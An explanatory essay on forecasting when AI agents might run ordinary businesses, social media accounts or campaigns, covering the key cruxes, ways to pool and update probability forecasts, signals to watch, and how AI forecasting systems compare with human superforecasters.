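Wiblin lists four uncertainties that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. They are how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether today's models lack some crucial ability, how far training on code improves other skills, and whether computing power will hold back automated research. Adoption is a further uncertainty in forecasts about businesses, social media and politics.

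#### Carry-over from coding to messy work

Whether AI's coding skill carries over to other work is probably the most important crux for the next two years, because the trend in software is strong and there is little evidence on whether other skills keep up. In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He still put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 below 30%. Someone who expected coding skill to carry over strongly would find it hard to hold both views.

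Wiblin counts AI's continued weakness at messy work as the only evidence from the first half of 2026 that pushed his forecast later. But overall, his forecast moved about a year earlier. He also notices that AI agents' plans for messy tasks are improving, even when the results are poor.

He says it would be a very big update for him if Andon Labs' shop or café made a profit while competing with human managers. That should also shorten the forecasts of people who expect to wait a decade or more, provided the profit doesn't come from curious visitors or sponsors. If instead the software horizon reaches a month or more by late 2027 but newly installed AI managers still lose money for the same strategic reasons as Luna and Mona, defenders of short timelines should expect AI-run businesses to arrive years later than AI-run software projects.

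#### Missing abilities

People who expect a long wait often say that current models lack something essential. Wiblin mentions the ability to learn from few examples, to cope with situations very different from the training data, and to have original insights. Models may also lack the ability to learn on the job.

The sceptics have already been wrong about part of this. Coding agents became useful in late 2025 without any obvious breakthrough in learning on the job. In July, original insight looked like a strong candidate for what AI still lacked, and Wiblin was slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. Two months later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. In mathematics, Ord still doubts whether AI can choose which questions are worth asking and invent new theories. Managers have to do something similar when they decide what the business should sell.

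Ord has a better argument about experience. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he compares a superintelligent AI that has just left the data centre to the most brilliant graduate in the world. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but Apple wouldn't make it chief executive, because it wouldn't know the company's culture and nobody there would have learned to trust it. He thinks reaching a senior level could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

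Copies of an AI can pool what they learn, which should shorten this delay. A thousand AI-run shops would gain a thousand years of shopkeeping experience in one year. But all of it would come from the same year, so if there was no recession that year, none of the copies would have managed a shop through one. They could read about earlier recessions, as human managers can, but none of those happened in an economy full of AI. The delay for a small shop is probably close to the short end of Ord's range, because many owners hire managers with only a few years' experience.

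To test directly whether AI can learn on the job, a developer could let an agent run a shop for a year, then have a fresh copy of the same model run a similar shop with the same budget but without the first agent's notes. If the experienced agent does much better, sceptics should give up the claim that AI can't learn on the job, even if the agent learns by writing notes instead of changing its own network. If a year's experience makes no difference, and newer models show the same result, defenders of short timelines should take the sceptics' claim seriously.

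#### Whether AI research speeds itself up

If AI makes AI research much faster, every forecast that extrapolates from past progress gives dates that are too late. The strongest public evidence for such a speedup comes from METR's confidential review, which found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

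Yet in the same month, August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which they describe in *at a glance* as early evidence from two case studies. Both findings can be right, because P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended research has no such answers. The dispute is therefore partly about whether skill at the first kind of work carries over to the second.

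Anthropic's own figures, which Wiblin reviews, have a similar problem. When the company's researchers looked back at cases where they had taken a wrong turn, Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time, but it is easier to improve on bad decisions. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was only 20%, and the judge was itself an AI.

History also gives some reason for doubt. An AI researcher told Wiblin that parts of a doctorate that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, mostly because of shared code. Yet progress stayed roughly constant over that decade because the remaining problems got harder. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens to thousands of people without a matching increase in speed.

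The general pace of progress is the best thing to watch. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in three, but the pace returned to normal over the next two months. Wiblin thinks the jump happened because the model was unusually large. If the index gained 30 points in 2027 without another jump in model size, sceptics such as Narayanan would have good reason to reconsider. A gain of 15 points in a year when AI did most of the research would be strong evidence against a rapid take-off.

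#### Limits on computing power

Researchers have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose half the time in a typical research project goes on waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI made all the other work instant, the project would go only

1 / 0.5 = 2

times as fast. If waiting takes 10% of the time, the limit is tenfold. Wiblin considers both a doubling and a tenfold or twentyfold increase possible after full automation, and says that nobody knows which is right. He also infers from Anthropic's report on Mythos that the company considers computing power a much more important input to its research than the number of staff.

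People with short timelines can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI that finds a way to train models with half the computing power has in effect doubled the supply of chips. Companies could also get more out of AI by letting it think for longer. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research in which AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, so a company could give an AI roughly 30 times as long on an important problem without paying more than it would for a person. This would be a one-off gain, and each further increase in thinking time helps less.

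The limit could tighten around 2030. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by diverting chips and memory from phones, games and other products, and Wiblin expects them to be using a huge share of the total supply by then. He thinks progress will probably slow down if AI isn't doing its own research by 2030.

A year in which AI companies' computing power grew much more slowly than its recent threefold rate would separate the two sides. If capabilities kept improving at the same pace, chips matter less than people with long timelines think. If capabilities also slowed, even with AI doing more of the research, automated researchers can't make up for slower growth in computing power. For forecasting whether AI could manage a shop by 2028, this disagreement matters less than carry-over, because most of the chips for the next year or two are already in use or on order.

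#### Speed of adoption

People can agree on all four other cruxes and still disagree by a decade about when AI will run most shops. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

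His main argument for a short gap is that AI can help with its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed specialists to install and run them, but a capable enough AI could connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. He thinks regulation is a very strong argument for a long gap, and it accounts for much of the probability he puts on a gap of more than three years.

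One of his readers found a bet in these numbers. Alexander had given a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, so the reader proposed odds of three to one on whether employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year. Other readers on Astral Codex Ten objected that the bet left out the diffusion gap. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030 through this route is

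0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

Fair odds would be 15 to one against that, and longer still against a collapse in employment by 2027. Another reader doubted that employment would fall at all, because the market for programmers has barely changed even though AI now writes most code in some companies. The dispute was therefore about how fast employers use AI and what happens to jobs when they do, although it had looked like a dispute about AI's abilities.

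The money that businesses spend on AI shows that many find it useful. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, and its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year. Customers are therefore paying well over twice what it costs to serve them, so cheap, loss-making prices can't explain the growth. But the growth has slowed. In the months before May, revenue was rising at a rate that would have multiplied it by 85 in a year. From $47 billion in May to the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for September, the yearly rate was

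(65 / 47)³ ≈ 2.6 times.

That is still very fast for a company of this size. But Anthropic's revenue and profit don't show whether its customers earn more because of AI, or let it make any decisions. A shop that pays for AI to write product descriptions adds to that revenue in the same way as one that lets AI choose the products.

Very small companies with very high valuations would be a more direct sign. In the panel's late 2025 wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reached a $10 billion valuation by the end of 2032. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave 5% for the end of 2027. Three such companies by then would surprise nearly everybody and suggest that new businesses can avoid the slow process of changing old ones, though high valuations may also reflect investors' hopes.

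Narayanan and Kapoor would have most reason to change their minds if software companies dismissed the people who decide what to build and answer for the result, and did well without them. People who expect quick adoption should change their minds if AI passes a fair trial of running ordinary shops and costs less than a human manager, but still manages fewer than 1% of shops two years later.

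## Combining forecasts and updating them

Suppose three people have argued about the cruxes and still disagree. They give chances of 60%, 20% and 5% that by the end of 2028 an AI agent could run an ordinary shop for a year, at a profit and without rescue. A shop owner who is about to sign a long lease and has no strong opinion about AI needs to combine these numbers into one forecast.

### Checking that everyone answered the same question

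Averaging the three numbers makes sense only if they answer the same question, and even people running a careful survey can get this wrong. The first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, published in late 2025, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. titotal points out in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that this is a guess about a share of people, not a probability. Similarly, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

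The two answers can differ a lot. Say a panel member gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Nobody can work out from the published 23% what the experts believed, because some of them probably gave a plain probability anyway. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

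The institute corrected the wording but defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that some members might call progress rapid whatever happened, but that their predictions of how colleagues would vote would still be useful. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, but would also ask for the probability of rapid progress itself. That seems right, since readers mostly want to know what the experts think will happen. Until the institute does, the 23% shouldn't be averaged with anyone's probability of rapid progress.

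A forecaster can sometimes convert a forecast for one question into a forecast for another. In the earlier example about a trial of 20 shops, a 35% chance of capable agents became a 10% chance of a published success, because somebody also had to organise the trial. Two people who give 35% and 10% may therefore agree completely, if one is forecasting capable agents and the other a published success.

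### Three ways to pool

The simplest way to pool the three forecasts is the mean, which is 28%. The median, the middle forecast, is 20%. The third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds for 60%, 20% and 5% are 1.5, 0.25 and 0.053. Their geometric mean is

(1.5 × 0.25 × 0.053)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27,

and converting back gives 0.27 / 1.27, or 21%.

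The methods differ most when somebody is very confident.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 5% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| 60%, 20%, 0.1% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| 95%, 20%, 5% | 40% | 20% | 39% |

When the sceptic's forecast drops from 5% to 0.1%, the mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic knows something relevant, such as a law that bans AI managers, but a serious flaw if the sceptic is merely careless. The median is safest for a large group that may include a few careless people, though it ignores how far the other forecasts are from it.

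The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean using a case in which one of several experts is well informed, but there is no way to tell which. The right answer is then the average of their probabilities. The same applies to models with incompatible assumptions. If one model assumes that coding skills carry over to management and another assumes they don't, the forecast should be an average weighted by how likely each assumption is.

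The post also shows that pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between "by 2028", "2029 to 2035" and "later or never". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry each period should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, or 97% in total. Anyone pooling whole distributions of dates therefore has to rescale the results or use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

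For single yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds has a better record than the median or the mean. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by 0.013 to 0.016, so the weighting mattered more than the choice among the three methods.

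If the forecasts for the shop each rest on one model, the mean is the right way to combine them, and it gives 28%. If they are considered judgements by well-calibrated people, the geometric mean of odds is better, and it gives 21%. Who is in the group affects the result more than the choice of method, since leaving out the optimist lowers the mean to 12.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 10%.

### Records and shared evidence

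Giving more weight to people who have been right before can improve a combined forecast, but only if their record covers similar questions. If the optimist counts twice, for example, the geometric mean of odds rises from 21% to 29%. Few forecasters have any record on AI running a business, and Epoch AI's survey results give little reason to favour people with short or long timelines either.

Track records can also mislead when events are rare. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who always answered 0% will have a better record than one who correctly answered 2%. People who always predict that AI won't change much could likewise have better records until it does. The essay adds that groups of forecasters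 with good records have disagreed about AI, so the forecast a reader ends up with may depend on which group they choose to trust.

Agreement is also less informative than it looks when people share their evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and two people then raise their forecasts to 25%. That takes the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, so each has found evidence that triples the odds. If one of them studied simulated vending machines and the other studied freelance projects, and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the odds should triple twice:

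1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or 50%.

The combined forecast is higher than either person's own. But if both relied on METR's chart of time horizons, they share a single piece of evidence, and the combined forecast stays at 25%.

Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast further from its starting point to allow for the separate evidence each forecaster has. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined forecast rises from two-thirds to four-fifths as the forecasters' information overlaps less. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information experts share, the weaker the case for extremizing, and sometimes it is better to pull the forecast back.

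Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n equally accurate forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than two. Many AI forecasters read the same blogs and extend the same trend, so a third person who has studied a real shop's accounts may add more than another twenty who have studied METR's chart.

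### Moving towards people who disagree, or holding firm

Someone who has made a forecast also has to decide how much to change it when others disagree. Philosophers discuss this as disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence.

Conciliationists think that peers who disagree should move towards each other's views. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. It would be odd for the first to reason that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43, since he could say the same about $45. Adam Elga adds that someone who always favoured her own answer could conclude, after many disagreements, that she was the better judge, without ever checking who had been right.

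Defenders of the steadfast view think a person may sometimes keep their opinion when others disagree. Thomas Kelly argues that the original evidence still counts. If it supports 20%, and one person correctly arrives at 20% while the other wrongly arrives at 60%, a rule that moves both to 40% treats good and bad reasoning alike. The rule also implies that two people with foolish opinions become reasonable just by averaging them. And since philosophers disagree about conciliation, conciliationists seem obliged to become less confident in it.

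Conciliation has the stronger case in AI forecasting because these forecasts depend on many small judgements that nobody can check. Unlike the friends at the restaurant, who can use a calculator, the forecasters have to wait until 2028 to find out who was right. Kelly's point still matters when one side has made an identifiable mistake, such as starting from last year's revenue. The other side should then explain the mistake instead of splitting the difference.

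Compromising too early also hides how much forecasters disagreed. If three people discuss a question and then all report 25%, an outsider can't see that they began at 60%, 20% and 5%, and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. It would be better for each to publish a forecast from before the discussion and another from after it.

### How far debate moves people

Forecasters start from different probabilities, and two large experiments suggest that discussion does little to reduce those differences. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must have equal forecasts if each knows the other's current forecast, knows that the other knows it, and so on. His theorem suggests that long discussions between such people should end in agreement.

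The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. After months of discussion, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, eleven of them worried about AI and eleven sceptical. They spent about two months reading, discussing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best crux they found that could be settled by 2030 was whether independent testers would conclude that AI had certain dangerous abilities. On average, they expected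 the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Both experiments were about catastrophe by 2100, and the second was small and deliberately recruited people with opposing views. Forecasts about shops in 2028 may be easier to change, because much of the relevant evidence will arrive within a year or two. The two people who argued about *AI 2027* found a crux that events settled in about a year. Still, it is more realistic for people to agree in advance on how much a given event would change their minds than to expect a long meeting to produce a consensus.

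### Working through one update

Bayes' rule turns such an agreement into numbers. The new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, that AI's skills carry over fast from coding to messy work. An AI-run shop without subsidies then turns a profit. She thinks this had a probability of 0.5 if skills carry over fast and 0.1 if they don't, so the evidence multiplies the odds by five:

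1/3 × 0.5/0.1 = 5/3, or about 63%.

She should also decide beforehand how much a loss would change her forecast. A loss has a 50% probability if skills carry over fast and 90% if they don't, so it would lower her probability that they carry over fast only to 16%.

This update also changes her forecast for the shop question. With Ana and Ben's earlier figures of 60% if coding skills carry over well and 5% if they don't, her forecast rises from 19% to 39% after a profit or falls to 14% after a loss.

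Ana and Ben would still disagree after the same news, even if they agreed about what it means. If they both accept the factor of five, Ana's forecast rises from 50% to 58% and Ben's from 10% to 23%, so the gap shrinks only from 40 points to 34.

The factor of five also applies only if she picked the shop before she knew the result. If ten companies try and only the profitable one gets into the news, she has learned only that at least one succeeded. With the same probabilities for each shop and independent results, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if skills carry over fast and 65% if they don't. The factor drops to about 1.5, and her probability rises only to 34%.

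A second profitable shop may raise the odds by less than the factor of five that the first did. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with medical tests. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't, a positive result raises the probability to about 1%. A second positive result adds less if whatever misled the first test tends to mislead the second too. Similarly, two shops run by the same company may both owe their profits to staff who quietly fix the agent's mistakes. Treating the shops as independent would raise the forecaster's probability to 89%. If the second shop multiplies the odds by only 1.5, her probability should be 71%.

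### Signals to watch

A signal is useful if it is much more likely to appear when capable agents are close than when they aren't. The table lists some for the next two years.

| Role | Would move the date earlier | Would move it later | Says little either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | In a month-long trial, companies started by AI earn as much as those of human founders under the same rules | Newer models still lose money in real shops because they choose the wrong products and prices | An AI-run company reports higher revenue but not its costs |
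| Social media | An agent with a public log gains 10,000 followers who had no prior interest in the project | After six months of full-time work, much better models still have only a few hundred followers | AI's share of uploaded songs or posts rises |
| Politics | Agents with public logs manage several campaigns in primaries or non-partisan races, and need fewer rescues each time | Campaigns that have tried an agent as manager go back to people | Spending on AI-made adverts reaches a new record |

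Record spending on AI adverts is probably about 90% likely in the next big US election whether or not agents can run campaigns. The factor is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so record spending should not change forecasts of what agents can do. The signals in the "later" column are evidence of what agents can do only if somebody seriously tries to use them for these tasks. If no one lets an agent manage a campaign in 2027, the lack of successful agent-run campaigns is mostly evidence about adoption.

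### Asking AI for the forecast

AI systems can now make forecasts too. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, but Tyler Cowen's prediction of one to two years already looks much better.

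The latest direct comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The choice of which AI systems to pool also mattered a lot, as a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

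The comparison is weaker on ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI was roughly level with superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

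The systems are also cheap. In July, Scott Alexander paid one $8 to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040, as he describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. It answered 7% after five minutes. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could have relied on the same published research.

Forecasts about AI-run shops, accounts and campaigns are harder for AI forecasting systems partly because they often involve conditions, such as how the forecast date would change if coding skills carry over. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

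AI progress is also hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. If AI systems make the same mistakes as human forecasters, adding their forecasts to the pool won't correct those mistakes.

AI forecasters can still help with the parts of a forecast that resemble ordinary questions, such as whether a café will survive the year or a state will restrict AI adverts. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that a single probability is of limited use to decision makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the point is sound. A café owner could ask an AI system for forecasts under twenty different assumptions about rent, wages and the price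 of AI, which would be too expensive to get from a human team. The answers would show which assumptions the forecast depends on, but they would still be one forecaster's opinion.

### Acting without choosing a date

A decision often needs less precision than a forecast. Suppose a break clause, which would let the shop owner end her lease early, costs $5,000 and would save her $40,000 if AI could run shops by the end of 2028. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above

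5,000 / 40,000 = 12.5%.

The three pooled forecasts of 28%, 20% and 21% are all above the threshold, so she can buy the clause without deciding which method is best. If the clause cost $10,000, the threshold would be 25%, and the choice of method would matter because only the 28% forecast is above that.

She may also be able to wait. Someone whose forecast is 19% shouldn't pay $10,000 now, but should if news of a profitable AI-run shop raises that forecast to 39%. Waiting works only if the landlord will still sell the clause at that price after the news. Otherwise, she might reasonably pay something now to keep the chance to buy it later.

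For longer plans, a shop owner who trusts two advisers equally should average their probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose one gives a 50% chance that AI can run a shop by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2035, while the other gives 5% and 40%, with a median of 2040. Averaging these gives about 28% by 2028 and 65% by 2035, which leaves a 35% chance that AI still can't run a shop by then. The midpoint of their medians is 2034, but a plan built around that year would suit neither forecast. A five-year lease with a break after two years would be tolerable whichever adviser is right, while a ten-year lease without a break relies on the second being right.
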